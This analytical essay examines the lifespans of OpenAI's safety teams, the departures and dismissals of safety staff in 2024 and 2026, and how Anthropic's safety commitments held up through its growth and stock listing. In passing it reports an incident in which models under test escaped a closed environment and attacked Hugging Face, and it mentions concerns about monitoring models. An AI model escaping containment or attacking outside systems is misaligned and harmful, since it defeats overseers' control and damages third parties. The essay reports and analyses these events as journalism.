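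In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, with a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025). The duties included testing what models can do, setting risk thresholds, and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on its release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The post was in Safety Systems, so Preparedness was by then part of a larger safety organisation. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

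In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to the newspaper, OpenAI gave responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* summarises the report and quotes Brockman defending the changes, which he said would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

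OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for repeating the claim in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It said that Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness and that it understood this to be the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that day. TNW also reported that Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job.

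The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that a different senior person now handles each type of risk and that Scandinaro no longer oversees them all. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. If dissolution means the end of a unit with its own leader and remit, the team lacks the leader even by OpenAI's account, since nobody heads it below Jain, who is responsible for all of safety. That alone doesn't prove a dissolution, because the team also seems to have had no head for much of 2025, and OpenAI still treated it as a team and eventually hired a head.

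No later report appears to settle the dispute. OpenAI could settle it by saying whether its specialists on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement belong to one unit, and who makes the decision when their findings conflict. Until then, the best description is that Preparedness lost its leader in July 2026 and may no longer be a separate team.

### How long the teams lasted

The table includes Safety Systems, although that team has not closed. *Program Manager, Safety*, an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2026, describes it as a working team responsible for evaluations, safeguards and deployment decisions.

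| Team | Remit | Leaders | Staff at the end | Dates | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Sutskever and Leike | About 25 | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and society for AGI | Brundage | Unknown | Unknown to October 2024 | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting and explaining OpenAI's mission | Achiam | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 | About 16 months |
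| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | Mądry, later Candela, then Scandinaro | Disputed whether it ended | October 2023 to July 2026 (Financial Times), or still open (OpenAI) | 33 months, or at least 34 by August 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Safe release of advanced models | Lilian Weng, Heidecke, then Jain | Still open in July 2026 | 2023 onwards | At least 31 months |

The two closed teams with known dates lasted ten and sixteen months. Their average of about a year is not a reliable estimate of how long a safety team at OpenAI lasts, because it leaves out the teams that survived longest. Safety Systems has outlived both, and so has Preparedness, even if the Financial Times is right.

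The number of closures also depends on what counts as a safety team and what counts as a closure. TNW counted three (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness), and including Mission Alignment makes four. Someone who accepts OpenAI's denial about Preparedness and excludes Mission Alignment as a communications team would count two. Any of these totals is defensible, so a count of closed safety teams is hard to interpret without a list of the teams it includes. Of the undisputed closures, only Superalignment's involved a team that did technical safety research.

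In each undisputed case, OpenAI closed the team when its leader left or took another job. It did not appoint a new head for Superalignment, AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, but it did replace the heads of Safety Systems and, until July 2026, Preparedness. The three teams that closed may each have been built around a particular person, and such teams are fragile at any company. The two that lasted longer did work that recurred with every new model, so OpenAI needed somebody to do it whoever was in charge. If this explanation is right, the pattern reflects what the company needed to release products, and work on more distant problems had less protection.

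### Whether safety staff need a team of their own

OpenAI defended the July 2026 merger and the changes to Preparedness by saying that both would integrate safety more closely with research and model development. There is a good argument for this. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when changing it is expensive and the launch date is fixed. Staff who work alongside the developers can raise problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. Chen's point about shorter release cycles strengthens the argument, because a slow outside review is harder to fit in when models are released closer together.

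According to TNW, a central team can also become a place where the company files warnings that nobody acts on. The people who write the assessments may also know less about the models than the people who build them. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons and regard the change as an improvement.

Superalignment gives some support to this view. It had its own name, a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Being on a separate team did not give its members much influence over the company.

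Critics reply that with a separate team, a named person is responsible for safety and can object. TNW argues that before July 2026, one identifiable team was responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, and that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold it to that judgment afterwards. A specialist inside a product team has a harder time objecting, because the launch may be their own manager's project and their pay and promotion may depend on that manager. If several specialists each see part of a risk, perhaps none will feel responsible for the whole.

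Kahn's sources can also be read as supporting the critics. They said that when Sutskever lost his position, Superalignment lost the only member with enough political capital to win it computing power. On this reading, the team did badly because the person in charge of it had lost influence, which is a reason to put someone more influential in charge of safety rather than no one. Both readings imply that the influence of the person in charge matters more than whether safety has a separate team.

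OpenAI now combines the two arrangements. Jain heads safety, but she reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. That executive can therefore settle a disagreement between research and safety without anyone more senior hearing of it.

A four-person panel outside the teams, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). This Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so its members do not report to Glaese or Chen. The committee could make up for some of the independence that the safety teams have lost. But it is small and depends on staff to report what they find. If embedded specialists settle their concerns within their own teams, the committee may never learn of a reason to halt a release.

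When a model passes its tests easily, separate and embedded safety staff will reach the same result, so most launches can't show which arrangement is better. The difference will show when an assessment favours delaying a product the company badly wants to release. If embedding works, safety staff will raise such problems early, developers will change the model, and OpenAI itself will announce any delay that is still needed. If embedding has mainly removed people who could object, outsiders and former employees will discover the problems after release, and it will emerge that somebody inside knew but had no way to take the matter past their manager.

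In August 2026, days after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. This is modest evidence in favour of embedding. Somebody at the company could evidently still delay a launch, but the people and procedures involved were probably much the same as in July, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. A similar decision in 2027 or 2028, after the old team's staff and habits had gone, would be stronger evidence.

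A fall in the number of formal objections would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that developers were fixing problems sooner or that specialists had stopped raising them. Telling which would require a record of the concerns staff raised at every stage of a model's development, when they raised them, who decided each one and what changed as a result. Kolter's committee is better placed than anyone outside the company to ask for that record.

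## Who left OpenAI's safety work and why

When OpenAI closed a safety team, most of its members took other jobs in the company. Fewer left OpenAI altogether, but several of those who did explained why in public, and their reasons are better evidence of the company's priorities than a reorganisation is. Most of the well-known departures happened in 2024 and 2026.

### The departures of 2024

William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, left early in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Superalignment, for leaking information. Fortune (2024) listed all three in May, when Sutskever and Leike resigned at almost the same time.

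Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which the blogger thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*. After a major security incident, he sent the board a memo about how well OpenAI was protecting its models and algorithms from spies, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. He says that before OpenAI fired him, interviewers questioned him at length about his views on safety and Superalignment's "loyalty" to the company.

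Sutskever and Leike ran the same team but explained their exits differently. Sutskever, who had been at OpenAI for more than eight years, wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. A month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike, who had been there for three years, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached "a breaking point".

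John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research. Within three months, two senior people had left for the same rival to do alignment research and had given nearly opposite accounts of OpenAI.

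In October Brundage left after more than six years. He wrote that AI was unlikely to be as safe and beneficial as possible without a concerted effort, and that he could "be more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He also mentioned limits on what he could publish. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him on policy, left soon after, naming his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team among her reasons. In November Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems, left after nearly seven years, saying she was ready for something new. She later co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

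### Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half had gone

The best-known figure for OpenAI's losses is Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by late August 2024. That is a loss of about 14 people, or about 47 percent. He described it as a slow and steady exodus during 2024.

The group worked on the long-term risks of AGI, such as how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers. It did not include staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. The group was a small part of the company, which had 770 employees in November 2023 according to Gizmodo, so OpenAI could lose half the group with hardly any change in total headcount.

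This estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, a critic of the company who had left in April and so probably learned of the later exits second-hand. The names reporters published suggest he was about right about the number who left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman lists Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. With Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, that makes 13.

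The original figure of 30 is harder to check because nobody has published a list, and it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. If the group had numbered 40, the same 14 exits would be a loss of 35 percent. Kokotajlo's figure also leaves out anyone who joined later, so it doesn't show how many people were doing this work by August. OpenAI told Goldman in a statement that it was proud of its safety record, but she quotes no different figure from the company.

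Kokotajlo said the exits had not been coordinated and looked to him like "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many of the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. He had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

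Kokotajlo said that his doubts began before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors afterwards "sealed the deal". He also said that in 2022 he and others had planned for companies to assess the long-term risks of AGI and commit voluntarily to how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments could then use the results as a template for laws. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful models, he called it in some sense a betrayal of that plan. Few of the others who left compared OpenAI so concretely with its own earlier position, though the company might reply that it had never promised to support any particular bill.

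### The departures of 2026

By mid-2026, Gizmodo was joking that leading safety at OpenAI was like drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Gizmodo's list of departures included Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years and explained why in the New York Times. According to KFGO's summary of her essay in *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, she had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users. Her objection was to how OpenAI earned money and had little to do with losing control of AI, so she counts as a safety departure only on a broad definition. But she is one of the few departing staff to name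 a specific commercial decision as the reason.

The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

Achiam and Heidecke both left in July. Achiam had been at OpenAI for more than seven years, the last five months or so as chief futurist. Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. OpenAI announced his exit together with the merger of safety and research. It is unclear whether he left because of the merger or OpenAI reorganised because he was leaving, so his exit cannot be assumed to be a protest.

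David Robinson's resignation was a protest. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He also directed the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. He had therefore been responsible for many of the documents in which OpenAI explained to the public why its models were safe enough to release.

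In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. His example was the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

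Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In the same article, OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

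Robinson's essay is good evidence that OpenAI takes too little care, but weaker evidence that it takes less care than it used to. Altman has long argued that the best way to develop AI safely is to let the public use it early and find its flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted two years before the essay. Robinson was attacking this old belief, which may have been reasonable when a failure meant an offensive chatbot but is much less so when it means a break-in at another firm. On this reading, OpenAI kept the same approach as the danger grew. But he also described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", which suggests that at least the pace had got worse.

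Robinson wrote in the essay that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He must have arrived in about spring 2023, some months after ChatGPT's release. If so few employees had been there longer, most of OpenAI's staff in 2026 had never worked there before the commercial rush, and hiring had probably changed the company's make-up more than all the safety departures combined.

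### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident, and METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals.

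OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its policies, but did not say what they were. ABC News reported that, after the researchers replied in public, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

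The researchers sent their four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In it they denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company.

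Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

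These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and Wang agree that OpenAI accused them of specific conduct, but they dispute whether that conduct broke any rule or was the real reason for their firing. 爱范儿 reports in Chinese that Achiam, by then a former employee, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a damaging step was justified. OpenAI has not said what kind of information was involved. In late October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

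OpenAI's safety staff keep getting into trouble over its confidentiality rules, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, perhaps because their work requires them to share information with auditors, other labs and sometimes the board. An engineer who works on ChatGPT's interface has little reason to send METR anything, and so has fewer chances to break the rules. Even a company that applied its rules fairly would therefore probably fire safety staff for information breaches more often than most other employees. But the same rules would also give a company an easy pretext for removing a critic.

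One can tell these apart by looking at how OpenAI treated other people who did similar things and whether METR keeps its access. The effect on colleagues depends instead on what they believe. If safety staff conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with an auditor, they will share less, even if OpenAI was right about all three people.

### What each kind of exit shows

The table sorts the main departures into protests, better offers, dismissals and ordinary career moves, based on what each person said and what OpenAI did. Some fit more than one type.

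| Person | Role | Time at OpenAI | Left | Next step | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | About 2 years | April 2024 | Founded a forecasting nonprofit | Protest |
| Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Unknown | By May 2024 | Founded an investment firm | Dismissal |
| Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | Over 8 years | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Better offer, perhaps also protest |
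| Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | About 3 years | May 2024 | Anthropic | Protest, with a better offer |
| Schulman | Co-founder, researcher | Over 8 years | August 2024 | Anthropic | Better offer |
| Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | Over 6 years | October 2024 | Independent policy research | Career move, partly protest |
| Weng | Head of Safety Systems | Nearly 7 years | November 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab | Career move |
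| Hitzig | Researcher | 2 years | February 2026 | Unknown | Protest |
| Achiam | Chief futurist | Over 7 years | July 2026 | Unknown | Career move, as far as is known |
| Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | About 5 years | July 2026 | Unknown | Career move, as far as is known |
| Robinson | Head of safety transparency work | 3.5 years | October 2026 | Unknown | Protest |
| Korbak, Balesni, Wang | Two safety researchers and a program manager | Unknown | By 1 October 2026 | Unknown | Dismissal |

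A protest shows that somebody who knew the company well thought it cared too little about safety. It is stronger evidence if the person gave up or risked something to make it, as Kokotajlo did when he risked most of his family's wealth. To support the argument that founding priorities fade, the person must also say that the company has changed. Leike and Kokotajlo both said so, and Hitzig objected to a new line of business.

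When people leave for a better offer, their departure tells us more about the job market than about their old employer, which may not have changed. A rival that suits them better may have appeared, as Anthropic did in 2021.

Dismissals could be the most direct evidence, because the company makes the decision. But in each of OpenAI's cases, the two sides dispute the reason, and the company has not disclosed the details. If OpenAI fired Korbak for being candid with METR, an auditor it had hired, that would be stronger evidence than several resignations, but if he had shared secrets METR didn't need, his dismissal would show almost nothing about how much OpenAI cares about safety.

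When someone leaves in an ordinary career move, the company's response can be evidence of fading priorities, though the departure itself is not. OpenAI found successors for Weng and Heidecke but not for Brundage.

Length of service further complicates the decay argument. Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage, Weng and Achiam had all been at OpenAI since its early years, and of these only Brundage criticised the company much as he left. The harshest public critics, Leike, Kokotajlo, Robinson and Hitzig, all arrived in 2021 or later. Early employees may have been more polite because they had more shares and older friendships to protect. The most worried of the founding generation had also probably left already to start Anthropic. Because the protests of 2024 and 2026 came mainly from people OpenAI recruited after its first five years, they are better evidence that the company disappointed its later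 safety recruits than that its founding generation left over safety.

### Whether the public exits are representative

Critics are almost certainly over-represented in the public statements, because people who leave a job contentedly don't usually write about why. Kokotajlo's estimate avoids this problem because it covers AGI safety staff whether or not they spoke publicly, but it doesn't include their reasons for leaving. For 2024, there is a rough count of the AGI safety staff who left, but a good explanation from only a few of them.

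Some sceptics also distrust the critics' motives. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay, one person on X proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, paraphrased such essays as "I have made enough money in AI, and now I can speak freely". Disclosure would be useful, but wealth better explains why someone can afford to criticise a former employer than why they would want to. A leaver who still holds shares could also lose money if the criticism damages the company.

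Departing employees also had a reason to keep their criticism private. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or even revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. When the terms became public, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

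The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The number of critical departures per year would probably rise after that month even if OpenAI had not changed, because people who left had become freer to speak. Some reasons for caution remained after the release. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited OpenAI for the new policy but said people might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

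In June 2024, Hilton signed an open letter from current and former staff, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that they accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. That was a fair complaint, though the agreements were part of the reason for the lack of detail. OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", which did nothing to inform outsiders. The critics of 2026 have been more specific. Robinson named the method he thought had failed, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang named the commitments they wanted OpenAI to keep.

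Safety staff may instead leave because they think the danger is closer. Even if OpenAI had put as much effort into safety in 2024 as in 2020, an employee who had come to expect AGI within a few years could reasonably decide that this was no longer enough and quit. This fits most of Robinson's explanation and part of Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo thought AGI was near and OpenAI wasn't ready for it. It doesn't fit Leike's claim that products had pushed safety aside, or Kokotajlo's claim that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked on AGI safety. Both men were describing a change in OpenAI, which an employee's shorter forecast would not cause.

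Goldman cites three other prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who consider the fear of human extinction overblown. If they are right, OpenAI lost little of practical value when these safety staff left. But its founding concern about safety could still have faded, whether or not that concern was justified.

Some staff leave because they expect to achieve more elsewhere, as Brundage did. An outside researcher can advise governments, compare companies and criticise all of them, and may be more useful in that role even if the former employer is doing everything right. But a company's own policies partly determine how much its researchers can achieve inside it. Brundage gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, and Kokotajlo separately told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained increasing say over what researchers could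 publish. If a lab makes publishing harder, more of its safety staff will sensibly decide that they can do more good outside, and their polite farewells will look like ordinary career moves.

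## How safety staff and teams fared at other companies

If commercialisation and growth weaken the safety imprint left by a company's founding, the effect should appear at other companies too. Companies founded out of concern for safety should start with more safety staff and stricter rules than their rivals, and that lead should shrink as their sales grow. Companies founded without that concern have no safety imprint to lose, so they should close safety teams only for ordinary reasons, such as a fall in profits.

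OpenAI's history can't show whether safety staff left because the company's founding priorities faded. Between 2021 and 2024 it released a very popular product, multiplied its staff, fought over who should run it and faced a new rival that wanted the same researchers. Any of these could have caused the departures. Anthropic is a better test because its founders put safety at the centre of the company and its revenue has recently grown more than tenfold in a year.

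### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues went with him or followed within months. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with six others: his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The usual explanation, which IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) repeats, is that they thought OpenAI gave safety too little weight. Amodei has put more emphasis on differing visions. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

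Several of Anthropic's founders were not safety staff in the narrow sense. Dario Amodei had co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and Tom Brown was the GPT-3 paper's first author. Four of the seven had worked on the research showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The group therefore took with it much of OpenAI's knowledge of how to build powerful models, as well as some of its concern about their risks. A count limited to safety staff would miss several of the people in what was probably the most important departure in OpenAI's history.

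Anthropic built its concern for safety into its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. In 2022 it held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, partly because it feared starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. That decision gave up a commercial lead while the company was young, so it is better evidence of a safety imprint than any founding document.

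Founders often leave AI labs. Anthropic is the exception, and all seven of its founders are still there. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, names Dario and Daniela Amodei and their five co-founders as the first members of a company that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. OpenAI had lost six of its eleven founders by the end of 2018, before it had a product to sell, and only three remained after Schulman left in August 2024.

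Apart from any shared belief, they have strong reasons to stay, since they control a company that has made them extremely rich. But OpenAI's founders also had strong reasons to stay, and two of them left in 2024.

### Growth and the stock market listing

Anthropic has commercialised very quickly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same period of 2025, and it had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Its revenue for the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion.

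Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a first share sale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion.

A listing can open a new sensitive period, and Anthropic designed its share structure to limit the change. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the trust still chooses most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely run the company while they stayed, and that the trust would take over once enough of them had left. He thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, losing several founders would matter much more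 than losing their opinions alone, because control of the company would pass to people who may have other priorities.

Ordinary employees also have some formal power, because they will receive a special class of shares that can vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Losing employees who hold a particular view could therefore weaken one of Anthropic's legal safeguards as well as its culture.

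Growth has already changed who works at Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team, describes himself as an early employee, although he joined in October 2024, more than three years after the company was founded. Most of his colleagues must have joined later. OpenAI's workforce had changed in the same way by the time Robinson left, so if that change alone could drive out safety staff, Anthropic should have begun to lose them too.

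### The resignations of Sharma and Coxon

Anthropic has had only two widely noticed resignations by people who cited the danger of AI, and only one of them was on its safety staff.

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left on 9 February 2026, according to *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He had led the Safeguards Research Team since Anthropic formed it in early 2025. Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that his work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research into why chatbots flatter their users.

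Sharma's letter is hard to classify. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that he planned to write and study poetry. He also wrote that while at Anthropic he had often found it difficult to let "our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic's practice fell short of its public statements. He mentioned constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he named no decision he objected to and did not claim that the pressure had grown. The letter therefore supports the view that commercial life strains Anthropic's values, but it is weak evidence that those values have faded since 2021.

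In a post on 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He was therefore not safety staff, but he could compare the two companies from the inside. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

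Coxon gave up his equity to leave about ten weeks before the listing, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it hard to accuse him of waiting to get rich before he spoke, as sceptics accused Robinson of doing. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's in May 2024 had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread so far because the public had by then turned against data centres, and that its reach doesn't show whether he was right. OpenAI in 2024 had lost perhaps half of its AGI safety researchers, while Anthropic in 2026 had lost one engineer, yet anyone who judged the labs by press coverage would conclude that Anthropic was in far worse shape.

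### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within days, several of Anthropic's senior safety researchers agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

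If departures count as evidence about whether concern for safety is fading, so should these public statements, which suggest that it has survived at Anthropic. People who run safety teams there can say publicly that the company has no solution to its central problem, and they apparently still think it is worth working there, whereas OpenAI's critics mostly spoke after they had left.

The same statements also show that concern may do little to restrain a company. Marks thinks the leaders of his employer, Anthropic, are more worried than its junior staff, yet they continue to build stronger models. Anthropic's leaders are not alone in their concern. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed an open letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. If an imprint is a set of beliefs, Anthropic's is intact and OpenAI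 may have kept more of its own than its critics suppose. An imprint defined as a willingness to give something up would have to be judged by the companies' decisions.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how Anthropic's belief that it was more responsible than its rivals survived while the effect of that belief reversed. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Each step followed from the belief, because anyone who holds it has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead of its rivals.

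This resembles the sedimented imprint that De Cuyper and colleagues found in a social venture, where the founders' trait lasted but came to serve another function. It also happened without any founder leaving. By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' report on Coxon, *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). Tracking only departures would not have revealed these changes.

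Zarkesh is one former employee, and he did not work on safety. His account of the early years must be second-hand, since he arrived in 2024. He also credits Anthropic with recent sacrifices: it invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, delayed the training of its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. It did the last two around the time of its listing, when one would expect commercial pressure to be strongest. A company whose founding concern had simply faded would probably not have done so. It is less clear whether these decisions will last, since Mowshowitz found that, in its prospectus, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

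### Why so few people have left Anthropic

"Not many people leave Anthropic," Zarkesh writes. He gives no figure, and Anthropic does not publish the number of its safety staff, so outsiders cannot calculate what share has left. But OpenAI lost about 14 AGI safety researchers in 2024 and closed its Superalignment team, and there is no public sign of anything similar at Anthropic.
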